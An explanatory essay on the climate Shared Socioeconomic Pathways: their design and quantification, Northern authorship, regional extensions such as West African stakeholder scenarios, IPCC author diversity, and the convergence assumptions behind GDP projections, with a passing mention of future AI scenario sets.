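# Politics, conflict and the Global South in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, and the lessons for AI scenarios

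## What the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways are

The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are five alternative accounts of how world society might develop up to 2100. Each has a written narrative, covering politics and institutions as well as population, economy and technology, and a matching set of numerical projections. Climate researchers use them as common assumptions. Estimates of future water shortages and of the cost of cutting emissions, for example, both depend on assumptions about population and income, and nobody can compare the results if those assumptions differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, drew on scenarios built from the SSPs in its sixth assessment report (AR6), published in parts between 2021 and 2023. A shared set of scenarios for artificial intelligence would also have to provide common assumptions, so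 the record of the SSPs is relevant to designing one.

*The roads ahead* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2015) presents the narratives. *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017) gives an overview of the numbers and the resulting emissions. Neither paper presents the pathways as forecasts.

### Two axes, five pathways

Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and adaptation means adjusting to the climate change that happens anyway. O'Neill and colleagues placed each pathway by how hard its society would find each task. These "challenges to mitigation" and "challenges to adaptation" refer to traits of the society, such as its energy system, schools and government, and not to how much the planet warms or how strict a climate target governments set.

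- SSP1, Sustainability, has low challenges on both axes. Cooperation between governments, firms and civic groups slowly improves, rich countries come to put well-being ahead of growth, and inequality falls between and within countries. Population stays relatively low, energy demand is modest, and strong institutions help people adapt.
- SSP2, Middle of the road, has moderate challenges on both. Social, economic and technological trends keep to their historical patterns, so that some countries do fairly well and others disappoint. Most economies are politically stable, and institutions make slow progress on schooling, safe water and health care.
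- SSP3, Regional rivalry, has high challenges on both. Nationalism and regional conflict turn governments towards security and self-sufficiency, trade barriers go up, and investment in education and technology declines. Incomes grow slowly, population in poor countries grows fast, and weak global institutions make it hard to cut emissions jointly or to cope with the consequences.
- SSP4, Inequality, has low challenges to mitigation and high challenges to adaptation. A well-educated, internationally connected society pulls away from a scattering of poorer ones, and a small elite holds the power. That elite has the low-carbon technology and can act quickly, while a large part of the population has little access to institutions that would help it cope.
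- SSP5, Fossil-fuelled development, has high challenges to mitigation and low challenges to adaptation. Competitive markets and heavy investment in health and education make the world rich fast, on coal, oil and gas. Wealth and engineered infrastructure protect all but a few from climate impacts, but the energy system is very hard to clean up.

The usual advice to scenario designers is to choose an even number of scenarios, since users tend to treat a middle case as the most likely. O'Neill and colleagues chose five because users of even-numbered sets had sometimes picked a favourite anyway. They stress that SSP2, the middle pathway, is no more probable than the others, and add that actual emissions had often been close to the upper bound of earlier scenario ranges.

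### A set designed backwards

Earlier scenario sets mostly sorted futures by their causes. The IPCC's scenarios of 2000, for instance, varied in whether societies favoured economic or environmental goals, and global or regional ties. The SSP designers instead fixed the outcome they needed, such as a world where both mitigation and adaptation are hard, and then looked for the features of society that would bring it about. They combined those features into a story and revised it until it implied the outcome. Futures researchers call this backcasting. Experts supplied the features at meetings and through structured surveys, and the final list had six groups: demographics, human development, economy and lifestyle, policies and institutions, technology, and environment and natural resources.

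With this method, five stories can cover the situations that matter for climate policy without anyone having to work through every combination of causes. But it also means some assumptions are in the pathways because the design called for them, such as those about fertility in rich countries. No single accepted theory predicts how birth rates will move where they are already low, so O'Neill and colleagues chose them partly to strengthen the challenges a pathway was supposed to present and partly to widen the range across the set. Low fertility and low migration give SSP3 a very old population in the industrialised world, which makes some climate impacts harder to handle.

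The designers also recognized that more than one story could fit the same corner, and that some futures fall outside the set. They name two of these, a world with low growth and high social and environmental sustainability, and one with medium to high growth and low sustainability of both kinds. They thought variants of SSP1 and SSP4 could cover these futures, and they invited other researchers to write such variants.

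All five pathways leave out climate change and any new climate policy. In SSP3, for example, people in 2090 suffer no extra droughts from warming. The omission is deliberate, because researchers add a level of warming or a policy afterwards and can measure its effect only if the starting world does not already include it. But Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), who designed the climate scenarios for the IPCC's next report, concede in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that they judge their scenarios plausible only on the assumption of no climate impacts. They write that this condition matters most where warming is greatest.

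### From the narrative to the IPCC report

Groups of five to ten specialists first turned the narratives into input tables. These tables are still in words, and describe such things as how fast energy technology improves and how tightly governments regulate land use in each pathway.

Modellers then made projections for each country. Each pathway has one projection of population, broken down by age, sex and education, and one of urbanisation. For gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces, three teams ran models with different assumptions about what drives growth, and the project adopted one team's results as the standard version, or "marker". World population in 2100 is about 7 billion in SSP1 and SSP5 and 12.6 billion in SSP3. In SSP2 it peaks at 9.4 billion. Average income per person in 2100 approaches $140,000 in SSP5 and stays around $20,000 in SSP3, in 2005 dollars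 adjusted for price differences between countries.

Population and GDP then went into six integrated assessment models (IAMs), computer models that link economy, energy, land use and emissions. In the baseline scenarios, which assume no new climate policy, Riahi and colleagues report annual carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 ranging from about 25 billion to more than 120 billion tonnes.

In a mitigation scenario, modellers set a limit on radiative forcing for 2100, and the model cuts emissions to meet it. Radiative forcing is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the climate system, measured in watts per square metre. A limit of 2.6 corresponds roughly to keeping warming below 2°C. The marker model for SSP1 met this limit with an average carbon price of about $9 a tonne, and the marker model for SSP5 met it with a price of about $25. No model met it under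 SSP3. Riahi and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the limit is impossible to meet in the real world, because a model can fail for technical reasons. They add that politics can also block cuts that are easy to make in a model.

Each mitigation run also needs assumptions about how governments would cooperate on climate, and the teams chose them mainly to reinforce the challenges already built into each pathway. In SSP1 and SSP4, all regions collaborate from 2020. In SSP2 and SSP5, they move to global cooperation between 2020 and 2040. In SSP3, the richer regions join over those two decades and the poorer ones only between 2030 and 2050. These assumptions account for part of the difference between the high cost of mitigation in SSP3 and the low cost in SSP1.

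In the last step, modelling centres around the world run the same climate model experiments under the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). A branch of CMIP, ScenarioMIP, selects the emissions scenarios. Climate Foresight's *Shared socioeconomic pathways* lists five core scenarios for AR6, from SSP1-1.9 with the lowest emissions to SSP5-8.5 with the highest. The first digit gives the pathway, and the number after the hyphen gives the forcing in 2100. Two of the five scenarios use SSP1, one each uses SSP2, SSP3 and SSP5, and none uses SSP4. According to van Vuuren and colleagues, simulations of these scenarios were central to the AR6 volume on physical climate science. The volume on impacts and adaptation made less use of them, because the literature on those topics had not caught up with the new scenarios. The volume on mitigation used them indirectly, through simpler climate models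 used to sort a much larger collection of IAM scenarios by temperature. Producing the scenarios and running the climate models took from 2015 to 2020, by which time several of the projected years had already passed.

The seventh report, AR7, will again use the SSPs. It is now being drafted, though governments had yet to agree on publication dates when Carbon Brief's *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* appeared. The seven new scenarios are named by emissions level, from "very low" to "high", and *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) shows which pathway each one uses. Four use SSP2, one each uses SSP1, SSP3 and SSP5, and none uses SSP4. Van Vuuren and colleagues explain that other storylines would have been possible, but that the IAM teams kept to the SSPs for practical reasons, since the models already included their detailed numbers. The new scenarios use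 a 2024 update of those numbers, which put the SSP2 population at 9.9 billion in 2100, about a billion more than before, and lowered income per person in most pathways by 10 to 25%. The new set also drops the no-policy baselines.

In the first round of scenarios, only SSP5 produced a baseline with forcing as high as 8.5 W/m², so the hottest future was also a rich, well-educated one with little trouble adapting. Riahi and colleagues noted at the time that this was awkward for studies of climate damage. The new "high" scenario uses SSP3 instead. Hausfather reports that the modelling teams found similar emissions under SSP3 and SSP5 and judged SSP3's fragmented world more relevant to high-end risks.

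### What became a number and what stayed in words

The basic SSPs project population, education, urbanisation and GDP numerically for each country. Inequality between countries follows from the GDP figures. The SSPs describe institutions, international cooperation, security and social cohesion only in words. O'Neill and colleagues deliberately used the narratives to cover what is hard to project, such as the quality of institutions and political stability. The table shows the urban share from Riahi and colleagues beside three of the descriptions from O'Neill and colleagues.

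| Pathway | Urban share of world population, 2100 | International cooperation | Institutions | Social cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | 92% | Effective | Effective nationally and internationally | High |
| SSP2 | 80% | Relatively weak | Uneven, modestly effective | Medium |
| SSP3 | 60% | Weak and uneven | Weak globally; national governments dominate | Low |
| SSP4 | 92% | Works for the connected economy, fails vulnerable groups | Work for the elite only | Low, stratified |
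| SSP5 | 92% | Effective for development, less so for the environment | Increasingly effective, geared to competitive markets | High |

Researchers can load the second column into a model as it stands. To use any of the other columns, they have to decide for themselves what "weak" means in, say, Kenya in 2060. The project made that decision for everyone when it set the dates at which regions join a climate regime, for example, but those dates cover only cooperation on climate. Riahi and colleagues could test the mitigation axis by comparing carbon prices, but they state that the scenarios do not quantify the adaptation dimension, so that half of the framework still rests on the descriptions.

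The SSP narratives contain a lot of politics. In SSP3, several regions move towards more authoritarian government with highly regulated economies. O'Neill and colleagues suggest this might happen because economic trouble in the major economies feeds protectionism, or because a territorial dispute grows into a larger conflict between major countries. They note that regional conflict reversed globalisation once before, on the eve of the First World War. In SSP4, power becomes concentrated in a small political and business elite, even in democracies, while vulnerable groups have little representation and conflict and unrest become more common. O'Neill and colleagues support this with research linking inequality to weaker social cohesion. SSP4 also counts as a world where mitigation is easy, largely because its elite can act fast. Even SSP5, which centres on economic growth, depends on a worldwide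 improvement in institutions that they acknowledge has little historical precedent.

Most of the narratives move steadily, without interruption, from present conditions towards their own positions on the two axes. O'Neill and colleagues left open whether some pathways should change direction partway. They mention surprises as a possible cause, such as a breakthrough in mitigation technology that moves SSP3 into the area SSP4 occupies. A war or a pandemic would also be a surprise, but they do not discuss either as a cause of such a change.

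Critics of the pathways say that a small group of experts, most of them at institutions in the Global North (broadly, the high-income countries), wrote the scenarios for everyone else. They also say that the projections leave out wars, pandemics and failing institutions, and assume that poor countries will catch up. Others object that the mitigation scenarios keep wide gaps between countries in income and energy use. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and state that their own scenarios do not address equity explicitly. Scenarios can have both too much catching up and too much lasting inequality, because the ratio between two incomes can shrink for decades and still leave one many times the other.

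## Who wrote the narratives, and who has rewritten them for regions

Twelve researchers wrote the SSP narratives, eleven of whom worked at institutions in the United States or Europe. Critics infer from this that the narratives reflect a Northern view of the future. Readers can test part of that claim because O'Neill and colleagues describe how they worked and explain many of their choices.

### The writing process

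Researchers agreed on a set of rough narratives at an initial expert meeting. At a later meeting, a broader group discussed drafts together with early numbers for the main drivers. The participants came from integrated assessment modelling, development research, futures studies, and the study of climate impacts, vulnerability and risk. O'Neill and colleagues list these fields but not the participants' countries. Specialists also took part in one formal and one informal survey. The twelve authors then revised the narratives, posted drafts for other scientists to comment on, and received 38 pages of comments from 18 reviewers.

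Much of the material for the SSP narratives came from older scenario sets: the IPCC's scenarios of 2000, those of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2005, and those in the UN Environment Programme's *Global Environment Outlook* reports. SSP1 shares features with the IPCC's earlier B1 scenario, SSP3 with A2, and SSP5 with the fossil-fuelled version of A1. O'Neill and colleagues noticed that scenario sets in this field keep returning to the same themes. They suggest that this may be because these themes are the ones that matter for climate research, or because there is "a certain lock-in" to one way of framing the future. They do not decide between the two explanations, and the second could apply to their own work, since they used the older sets as a starting point.

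Keywan Riahi, one of the twelve, had also worked on the IPCC's earlier scenarios, published in 2000. He began working with the IPCC in the 1990s, according to *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon, 2023), an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief. His institute, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, led the 2000 report.

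The table shows the institutions of the twelve narrative authors, as listed in their paper, and of the three teams that projected GDP for each country.

| Country | Institution | Narrative authors | GDP team |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National Center for Atmospheric Research, Boulder | O'Neill, van Ruijven | |
| United States | University of Washington, Seattle | Ebi | |
| United States | University of Denver | Rothman | |
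| United States | Columbia University | Levy | |
| United States | Hunter College, New York | Solecki | |
| Germany | Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research | Kriegler | Yes |
| Germany | University of Stuttgart | Birkmann | |
| Netherlands | PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency; Utrecht University | van Vuuren | |
| Netherlands | Wageningen University | Kok | |
| Austria | IIASA; Graz University of Technology | Riahi | Yes |
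| Thailand | Stockholm Environment Institute, Bangkok office | Kemp-Benedict | |
| France | Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Paris | | Yes |

No narrative author worked at an institution in Africa, Latin America, China or South Asia, and the one author in Bangkok worked for an institute headquartered in Sweden. Among the narrative authors, Kriegler also co-wrote the Potsdam team's GDP projections and O'Neill co-wrote the urbanisation projections. The GDP projections that became standard came from the OECD, whose members are mostly high-income countries.

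Where an author works is only a rough guide to what they know. Riahi, for instance, has both Iranian and Austrian nationality. But location does affect who attends the meetings and which colleagues an author asks for comments.

### What the authors chose and what the design required

The argument that authorship shaped the content is that evidence and theory leave much about the next eighty years open, so the authors had to use judgement, and people judge by what they have seen and read. Authors who nearly all work in rich, stable countries may, without any bad faith, take stability as normal and see poor countries mainly as places that either catch up or fail to. It is harder to show that other authors, given the same task, would have written something different. Without running that experiment, a critic can still check whether the design of the scenario set required each feature, since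 other authors would have had to include the required ones too.

Several features of the narratives do come from the framework's design. The framework called for a world in which mitigation is easy and adaptation is hard. Earlier scenario sets contained few such worlds, so O'Neill and colleagues discuss this one, SSP4, at greater length. Authors who only repeated familiar stories would probably have left it out. SSP4 is also the pathway in which the exclusion of poor people from politics matters most, so the design led the authors to a subject that critics accuse them of neglecting.

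The pathways hold a steady course for a similar reason. Each has to end up in its own corner of the two axes, and any setbacks tend to help it get there. In the longer version of SSP1, for example, periodic tragedies expose the harm done by inequality and environmental damage, which builds support for reform.

Elsewhere, the framework specified an outcome but not how the world would reach it. SSP1 needed poor countries that could cope with climate change, but the framework did not require rich countries to lead the shift to sustainability. In the narrative, the shift is strongest in rich countries, which supply poorer ones with money, skills and technology. In SSP5, poor countries prosper as global markets integrate. In SSP3, where the world splits into blocs, growth is slow in every region. So the set has no future in which a poor region does well largely by its own efforts while the rest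 of the world is divided or indifferent. The writers chose this, and a group from Lagos or Dhaka might have chosen differently.

The treatment of war in SSP2 was also a choice. O'Neill and colleagues define the middle pathway as consistent with typical patterns of the past century, and in its longer version tensions within and between countries boil over "only rarely, and never catastrophically". But the past century includes the Second World War and many civil wars, and the framework required only moderate challenges, which a world with some catastrophic wars could also present. A calm middle pathway may seem more natural to people in Boulder or Utrecht than to people in a country that has recently been at war. This is plausible, but the paper has no evidence to confirm it.

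The writers' disciplines, rather than their location, may explain why the narratives give war little attention. The fields that O'Neill and colleagues list for their meetings do not include political science or the study of armed conflict, though they did draw on one paper about governance and political economy, and on published research linking inequality to unrest. Modellers and climate specialists from the Global South might also have given war little attention, because their training would lead them to focus on energy, land and population. The effects of discipline and location cannot be separated using the record of the writing process.

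### Extensions as the reply

The main reply to the criticism is that the set is open to additions. O'Neill and colleagues call their narratives "basic" SSPs, which contain little more than is needed to place a pathway on the two axes. They expected others to write extended versions for particular regions and sectors, and wrote that the storylines are "canonical, but the canon is not exclusive". They also considered the objection that a global story may be the wrong place to begin if difficulties with adaptation are mostly local. They answered that local conditions depend partly on energy prices, trade and international institutions, and that a global story helps people choose local assumptions even where those links are weak.

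O'Neill and colleagues said that an extension should use assumptions consistent with the basic SSPs. Under this rule, a group in Ghana can add detail to SSP1, but it cannot decide that SSP1 is wrong about Ghana and still call the result an extension. O'Neill and colleagues did ask that any later revision of the global narratives include lessons from local studies, but they did not set up a procedure for this.

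Many researchers took up the invitation. Pedde, Kok and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging regional perspectives of global climate change scenarios*, mention a database of more than 1,370 extensions of all kinds. For their own review, they found 155 studies published between 2014 and 2021 that added knowledge about a region or sector and explained how they had adapted the global narratives. The review is fairly critical, though two of the nine reviewers, Kok and Kemp-Benedict, were among the twelve people who wrote the narratives.

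The reviewers sorted the studies into five perspectives, using criteria such as whether local people took part and whether the work went from global to local ("top-down") or from local to global ("bottom-up").

| Perspective | Studies | Typical approach |
|---|---|---|
| Impacts first | 103 | Researchers feed SSP numbers into models of regional impacts, mostly top-down |
| Multiscale first | 28 | Participants write regional stories and relate them to the global ones; some teams add numbers |
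| Adaptation first | 9 | Local people describe conditions for adaptation, often in a city |
| Local and narrative quantifications | 7 | Researchers turn selected local features into numbers |
| Framing | 5 | Researchers work out methods for moving from global to regional stories |

The review's counts add up to 152, not 155, but this small discrepancy does not affect the overall pattern. About two-thirds of the studies belong to the first group, and only seven of its 81 fully top-down studies involved any form of participation. The reviewers searched specifically for bottom-up and narrative-driven studies, so the share of top-down work in the whole literature is probably higher. They also cite an estimate that, by 2023, only 3% of the literature extending the SSPs dealt with adaptation.

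Pedde and colleagues describe two ways of using the global pathways. Some teams treat an SSP as a boundary condition, a fixed outer assumption that the regional work must respect. Others treat it as a boundary object, a common reference that different groups can interpret in their own way. Most of the impact studies use the SSPs as boundary conditions. The extension reply is weak for those studies, because the researchers add local data but keep the global assumptions unchanged.

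The studies in the review cover every inhabited continent, although about a third focus on Europe. In 68% of them the authors were based in the country they studied, and for studies in the Global North (a term the article does not define) the figure was 81%. First authors worked mostly in Western Europe, the United States, Japan and China, and none was affiliated with an institution in Africa. First authorship is a crude measure because it leaves out co-authors and workshop participants, but that is unlikely to explain a count of zero for the whole continent.

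The global stories also fitted badly in parts of Europe, which suggests that some of the gap lies between global experts and local people anywhere, not only between North and South. Participants in Hungary doubted that the rapid fossil-fuelled growth of SSP5 was credible for them. In Flensburg, in northern Germany, local people preferred "as little change as possible", and the research team replaced SSP4 with something closer to SSP2. The Flensburg case also points to a risk in participatory methods, because people tend to choose futures they recognise, and a set of scenarios written entirely that way could end up narrower than the one it replaces. Pedde and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the diversity of scenarios and their resonance with local views.

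The framework's leading developers have acknowledged part of the criticism. *Achievements and needs for the climate change scenario framework* (2020), an assessment led by O'Neill, concluded that researchers had widely adopted the framework and that it was largely meeting immediate needs, with "some mixed successes". According to Pedde and colleagues, it also identified a need to make the SSPs more relevant and legitimate by including more regional perspectives. Pedde and colleagues judged that this need remained in 2025.

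### Four scenarios from West Africa

The most useful case for testing the effect of authorship is one where people in a poor region wrote their own scenarios before comparing them with the SSPs. *Linking regional stakeholder scenarios and shared socioeconomic pathways* (Palazzo, Vervoort and colleagues, 2017) reports on such a project in West Africa. A research programme on climate and agriculture under CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, ran the project to help governments in the region test their farm and food policies against several possible futures up to 2050.

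Ninety-four people took part in three workshops. They came from agriculture and environment ministries, weather services, research organisations, civil society groups, international charities, universities and the media. The workshops focused on Mali, Niger, Burkina Faso, Senegal and Ghana, and regional organisations also sent people. The organisers included staff from the agriculture office of the Economic Community of West African States and from a West African agricultural research council. They chose professionals partly for their influence inside their own organisations, so the participants were not a cross-section of the region. Three of the resulting paper's eleven authors worked at institutions in Mali or Niger, and the first author worked at IIASA.

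At the first workshop, participants picked the two uncertainties they thought most important for the region, both of which concerned governance. One was whether the state or non-state actors (companies and civil society) would lead development, and the other was whether short-term or long-term priorities would dominate policy. Participants regarded economic and population growth as important but less uncertain, and let them follow from the politics. The quantified SSPs, by contrast, give numbers for population and GDP but describe government only in words.

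The second workshop produced a narrative for each of the four combinations. In the third, participants used plus, minus and equals signs to mark how indicators such as income, crop yields and farm input prices would change, and gave a reason for each. The researchers then matched each scenario to the SSP it most resembled. The table includes some of the reasons Palazzo and colleagues recorded.

| Scenario | Who leads, with what priorities | Closest SSP | What the participants added |
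|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Determination | State, long-term | SSP1 | Little money from outside the region; corruption while institutions are changing |
| Cash, Control, Calories | State, short-term | SSP5 | Governments sometimes cushion farmers against rising input costs, in order to stay in power; growth stalls |
| Civil Society to the Rescue? | Non-state, long-term | SSP2 | Charities and firms fill in for weak governments; farmers who already have means gain most |
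| Save Yourself | Non-state, short-term | SSP3 | Cartels and large informal economies; investors favour cash crops and staple foods suffer |

In the global SSP1, industrialised countries help pay for the progress of poor ones. The West African participants wrote a future almost as good (first row), but assumed that the region would have to finance it alone, so investment is lower than in SSP1. The global set has no self-reliant success of this kind. The participants also put conflict into all four scenarios, including the two hopeful ones.

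The two groups had different tasks as well as different members, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who wrote the scenarios. The West African group started from causes because it had to produce scenarios for regional food policy, while the SSP authors started from outcomes because they had to span two kinds of climate challenge. Some of the attention to governance may come from asking officials what worries them about their own policies. The difference over outside finance is harder to explain this way, since a brief about food policy does not imply that foreign donors will stay away.

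The researchers then put the scenarios into numbers using two global models of agriculture, GLOBIOM from IIASA and IMPACT from the International Food Policy Research Institute. For each scenario, they started with the matching SSP's West African values for population, GDP, crop and livestock yields and the cost of farm inputs, then raised or lowered them according to the participants' signs and stories. Even the starting values for crop yields depended on the SSPs, because the modellers had estimated them from the relationship between yields and income per person.

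The biggest change was to growth. Income per person rises in all four scenarios, but by 2050 it is below the SSP projections for the region in every one. In Cash, Control, Calories, income climbs quickly at first and then declines slightly after 2040. In Save Yourself, it goes through cycles of growth and recession. The researchers made these adjustments to reflect uncertain government and political stability. People who know the region's politics, and the modellers working with them, thought lower growth fitted even their most successful scenario. This does not prove that the SSP figures for West Africa are too high, since the participants could not predict 2050 any better than the economists.

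The figures used in the models did not always match the participants' judgments. For Save Yourself, participants had marked strong growth in income per person in every period, citing "dynamic growth" and a large informal economy, though they added that society as a whole would be worse off. In the models, Save Yourself has the slowest growth of the four scenarios, which is closer to the slow growth in SSP3, the matching global pathway. The main text of the paper does not explain the change. The researchers had checked the signs against the narratives for consistency, because small groups had filled them in separately, and they may have concluded that strong growth did not fit with a failing state.

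Other material never reached the models. Neither model could represent inequality or the quality of health and other services, which participants had discussed. Land use and food prices were also on their list, but the models calculate those themselves. The participants had described the struggle over regional cooperation at length, but in the models it became mainly a change in the cost of farm inputs.

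The researchers also kept the rest of the world on SSP2 in all four scenarios, with 9.2 billion people in 2050 and average income per person doubling to around $16,000. They did this to isolate the effects of changes within West Africa. As a result, a scenario matched to SSP3 takes place in a world without regional rivalry, and one matched to SSP1 takes place in a world that has not turned towards sustainability. The scenarios therefore cannot show how West Africa would fare if global trade broke down.

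Linking the scenarios to global models did produce results that a purely regional exercise could not have. Self-Determination has the highest crop yields of the four scenarios, and mostly keeps that lead even when the models apply climate damage to it alone. Because farming pays better in Self-Determination, more land in the region is converted to farming than in the other scenarios. But for each hectare converted, farmers outside the region convert about 3.6 fewer hectares, roughly half of them in other parts of Africa. Climate change raises crop prices by about 15% by 2050 in Save Yourself, compared with 4% in Self-Determination.

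Cash, Control, Calories has similar priorities to SSP5, with growth first and social spending in reaction to events. But Palazzo and colleagues rank its adaptation challenges as intermediate, compared with low in SSP5, because stop-and-start investment leaves the region less prepared. If they are right, a growth-first strategy makes adaptation easy only when governments stick to their plans. The SSP5 narrative meets that condition by assuming that institutions steadily improve.

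A press release carried by the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft reports that policymakers used the scenarios in 2015 to test Burkina Faso's national plan for the rural sector, which led to 22 recommendations, and that versions of them were used to examine Ghana's livestock policy in 2016. Palazzo and colleagues argue that the scenarios' usefulness depended on starting from West Africa's own concerns. They write that translating the SSPs directly would have been quicker but would not have guaranteed that the scenarios addressed what mattered to regional policymakers.

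The reply that the SSPs can be extended is partly right. People outside the original group can write scenarios that differ from the SSPs in substance, and governments can use them. But the West African project needed three workshops, two global models and international research funding, and its lower growth figures are used only in its own study. Anyone who takes GDP for Ghana from the SSP database still gets the global team's projection.

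### IPCC authors and scenario authors

IPCC authors don't write the SSPs, so the IPCC's growing diversity does not answer the criticism of SSP authorship, though people sometimes cite it. IPCC authors assess published research, including studies that use the SSPs, and report how far the evidence supports a conclusion. The IPCC's scenarios of 2000 came from one of its own reports, but it does not formally coordinate the SSPs. Pedde and colleagues note that researchers at the time saw this independence as an advantage, because it was supposed to let in a wider range of scientific communities and regions.

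One effect was that the IPCC's procedures for balance did not apply. Scientists who want to be IPCC authors go through a national contact office, usually in a ministry, which sends a selection of names to the IPCC. The IPCC's bureau (its chair, vice-chairs and the co-chairs of the working groups) then chooses among them, aiming for a range of backgrounds. One co-chair of each working group must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The SSP narratives had no comparable selection process, and their author group formed out of the meetings.

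More than 660 scientists from 90 countries will write the three main volumes of AR7. Tandon (2025) counted them for Carbon Brief in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* and found that 280, or 42%, work at institutions in the Global South, which she defines as everywhere outside North America, Europe, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. She had earlier found that the share was 11% in the first assessment report of 1990 and 38% in AR6. Counted by citizenship, half of the AR7 authors come from the Global South. The two AR7 figures differ because many scientists from poorer countries work in richer ones, and some IPCC authors have told Carbon Brief that it is often easier to apply through a Northern institution.

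The 42% figure should be interpreted with some care. Its definition of the Global South includes Saudi Arabia, where 13 of the authors work, though only five are Saudi citizens. Around 70 authors are from Africa and around 80 from South America, compared with more than 200 from Europe, including 59 from the United Kingdom.

A more diverse group of IPCC authors can give more weight to criticism of the scenarios and look harder for regional studies, but in that role they cannot change the scenarios they assess. For example, critics objected to how AR6's mitigation pathways divide income and energy between countries, but modelling teams had produced those pathways and the IPCC's authors had collected them. Some people both produce scenarios and assess them. Riahi has worked on eight IPCC reports, and in Tandon's ranking of institutions by number of IPCC authors across three decades, IIASA came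 third and the Potsdam Institute fourth. Both institutions also produced GDP projections for the SSPs.

Of the three AR7 volumes, the one on impacts and adaptation has the highest share of authors from the Global South, and the one on physical science has the lowest. Most regional versions of the SSPs deal with impacts and adaptation, so the most geographically mixed of the three author teams will probably assess them.

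## The projection that Congo becomes as rich as France

In 1970, the average person in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was better off than the average person in Bangladesh. By 2016, after decades of corruption and civil war, the average Congolese was much poorer. Yet the OECD's GDP projections, the standard version for the SSPs, show Congo reaching French income levels by 2100. Petrova and Hegre (2024), who study armed conflict at Uppsala University, compared Congo's projected path with those of France, Bangladesh and Afghanistan and asked whether it was plausible.

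The OECD team reached this result with one model for 176 countries, not through a study of Congo. In that model, poorer countries tend to grow faster than richer ones, so the ratio between their incomes shrinks. Economists call this income convergence.

### How the models let poor countries catch up

All three teams that projected GDP for the SSPs started from the augmented Solow growth model. Robert Solow's original version, from 1956, explains output by labour, technology, and capital such as machines and roads. Each extra unit of capital adds less than the one before, so investment pays better where capital is scarce. Poor countries can also copy technology that rich ones had to invent. The augmented version adds human capital, meaning the education and skills of the workforce. A simplified form of the model fits in one equation:

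growth of income per person = g + λ × (ln L − ln y)

Here y is a country's present income per person, and L is its long-run level, the income that its schools, investment and other conditions can support. Better education raises L. Growth from advancing technology is g, and ln is the natural logarithm, used to measure the gap between L and y in proportional terms. The speed of convergence, λ (lambda), is the share of the remaining gap that a country closes each year.

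Suppose a country's income is one-sixteenth of its long-run level and λ is 2% a year. At first it grows about 5.5 percentage points a year faster than g. After about 34 years it has closed half of the logarithmic gap, so its income is a quarter of the long-run level and its growth advantage has halved. Halving the gap takes 69 years if λ is 1% a year, and less than 14 if it is 5%. *Long-term economic growth and environmental pressure*, a conference paper by Dellink on an early version of the OECD model, gives speeds of 1 to 5% a year, depending on the driver of growth.

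Fast convergence does not make a country rich if its long-run level, L, is low. A country with few schools and little investment may already be close to L, which leaves it little catching up to do. All three teams adopted this version of the theory, called conditional convergence. Dellink points out that it does not necessarily bring poor countries up to rich-country incomes. Congo's income in 2100 therefore depends heavily on the long-run level modellers assign it.

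In the OECD model, a country's long-run productivity (what it gets out of given amounts of labour, capital and energy) depends on a growth rate common to all countries, on how tightly the country regulates its product markets, and on a "country effect", a number that captures whatever else has set the country apart in the past. Describing the revised model in *Updating the economic projections of the SSPs*, Dellink, Chateau and colleagues (2024) explain that the country effect disappears over time, which avoids a jump between the historical trend and the long-run one. For Congo, that number presumably includes much of the damage from war and misrule. As it fades, little apart from market regulation keeps Congo's productivity target below that of France. Investment rates also move towards a balanced long-run level, and unemployment in every country moves slowly towards 2%.

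The IIASA projections use a different method. Crespo Cuaresma, in *Income Projections for Climate Change Research*, estimated the speed of convergence from the growth of 120 countries between 1970 and 2010. He found that it rises with the share of working-age people with some tertiary education, because educated workers find it easier to adopt foreign technology. His estimates imply that a country with no such workers closes about 6% of its gap each year, and one where they make up a fifth of the working-age population closes nearly 8%. These speeds are higher than the OECD's, but each country converges towards a level estimated from its own history, and that level can be low. The projections also assume that countries' institutions grow more alike, at a pace that depends on the pathway's narrative.

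*Future growth patterns of world regions*, by Leimbach, Kriegler and colleagues in Potsdam, covers 32 world regions. It assumes that productivity in the leading economy grows by 0.7% a year in SSP1, SSP2 and SSP4, 0.35% in SSP3, and 1.05% in SSP5. Other regions first continue their own recent trends and then move towards the leader. Congo has no projection of its own in the paper because it belongs to a region of 40 African countries that also includes Ghana, Ethiopia and Nigeria.

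| | OECD | IIASA | Potsdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | 176 countries | 144 countries | 32 regions |
| What sets the speed of convergence | The pathway, openness to trade and country effects | Share of working-age people with tertiary education | The pathway and the region |
| Speed in SSP1 | High | Depends on education | High |
| Speed in SSP2 | Medium | Depends on education | Medium |
| Speed in SSP3 | Low | Depends on education | Low |
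| Speed in SSP4 | Medium-low for poor countries, medium for others | Depends on education | Low for poor regions, medium for others |
| Speed in SSP5 | Very high | Depends on education | High |

The OECD column follows Dellink's early version, and the later model may differ in detail.

### Fourteen projections out of fifteen

Three teams each projected economic growth for the five pathways, producing fifteen sets of projections. In *On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, Buhaug and Vestby (2019), of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, plotted each set against present income. In fourteen of the sets, poorer countries grow much faster than richer ones. Buhaug and Vestby also plotted average growth since 1970 against income in that year. The trend line was almost flat, meaning that poor countries had grown about as fast as rich ones on average, though their growth rates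 varied far more.

SSP3 should be among the hardest pathways for poor countries, since trade shrinks and investment in education declines. Buhaug and Vestby examined the twelve countries whose income per person was below $1,000 in 2013, including Congo, Mali, Niger and Zimbabwe. In the OECD's version of SSP3, these countries grow by an average of 3.2% a year until 2100. Between 1970 and 2013 they grew by 0.1% a year.

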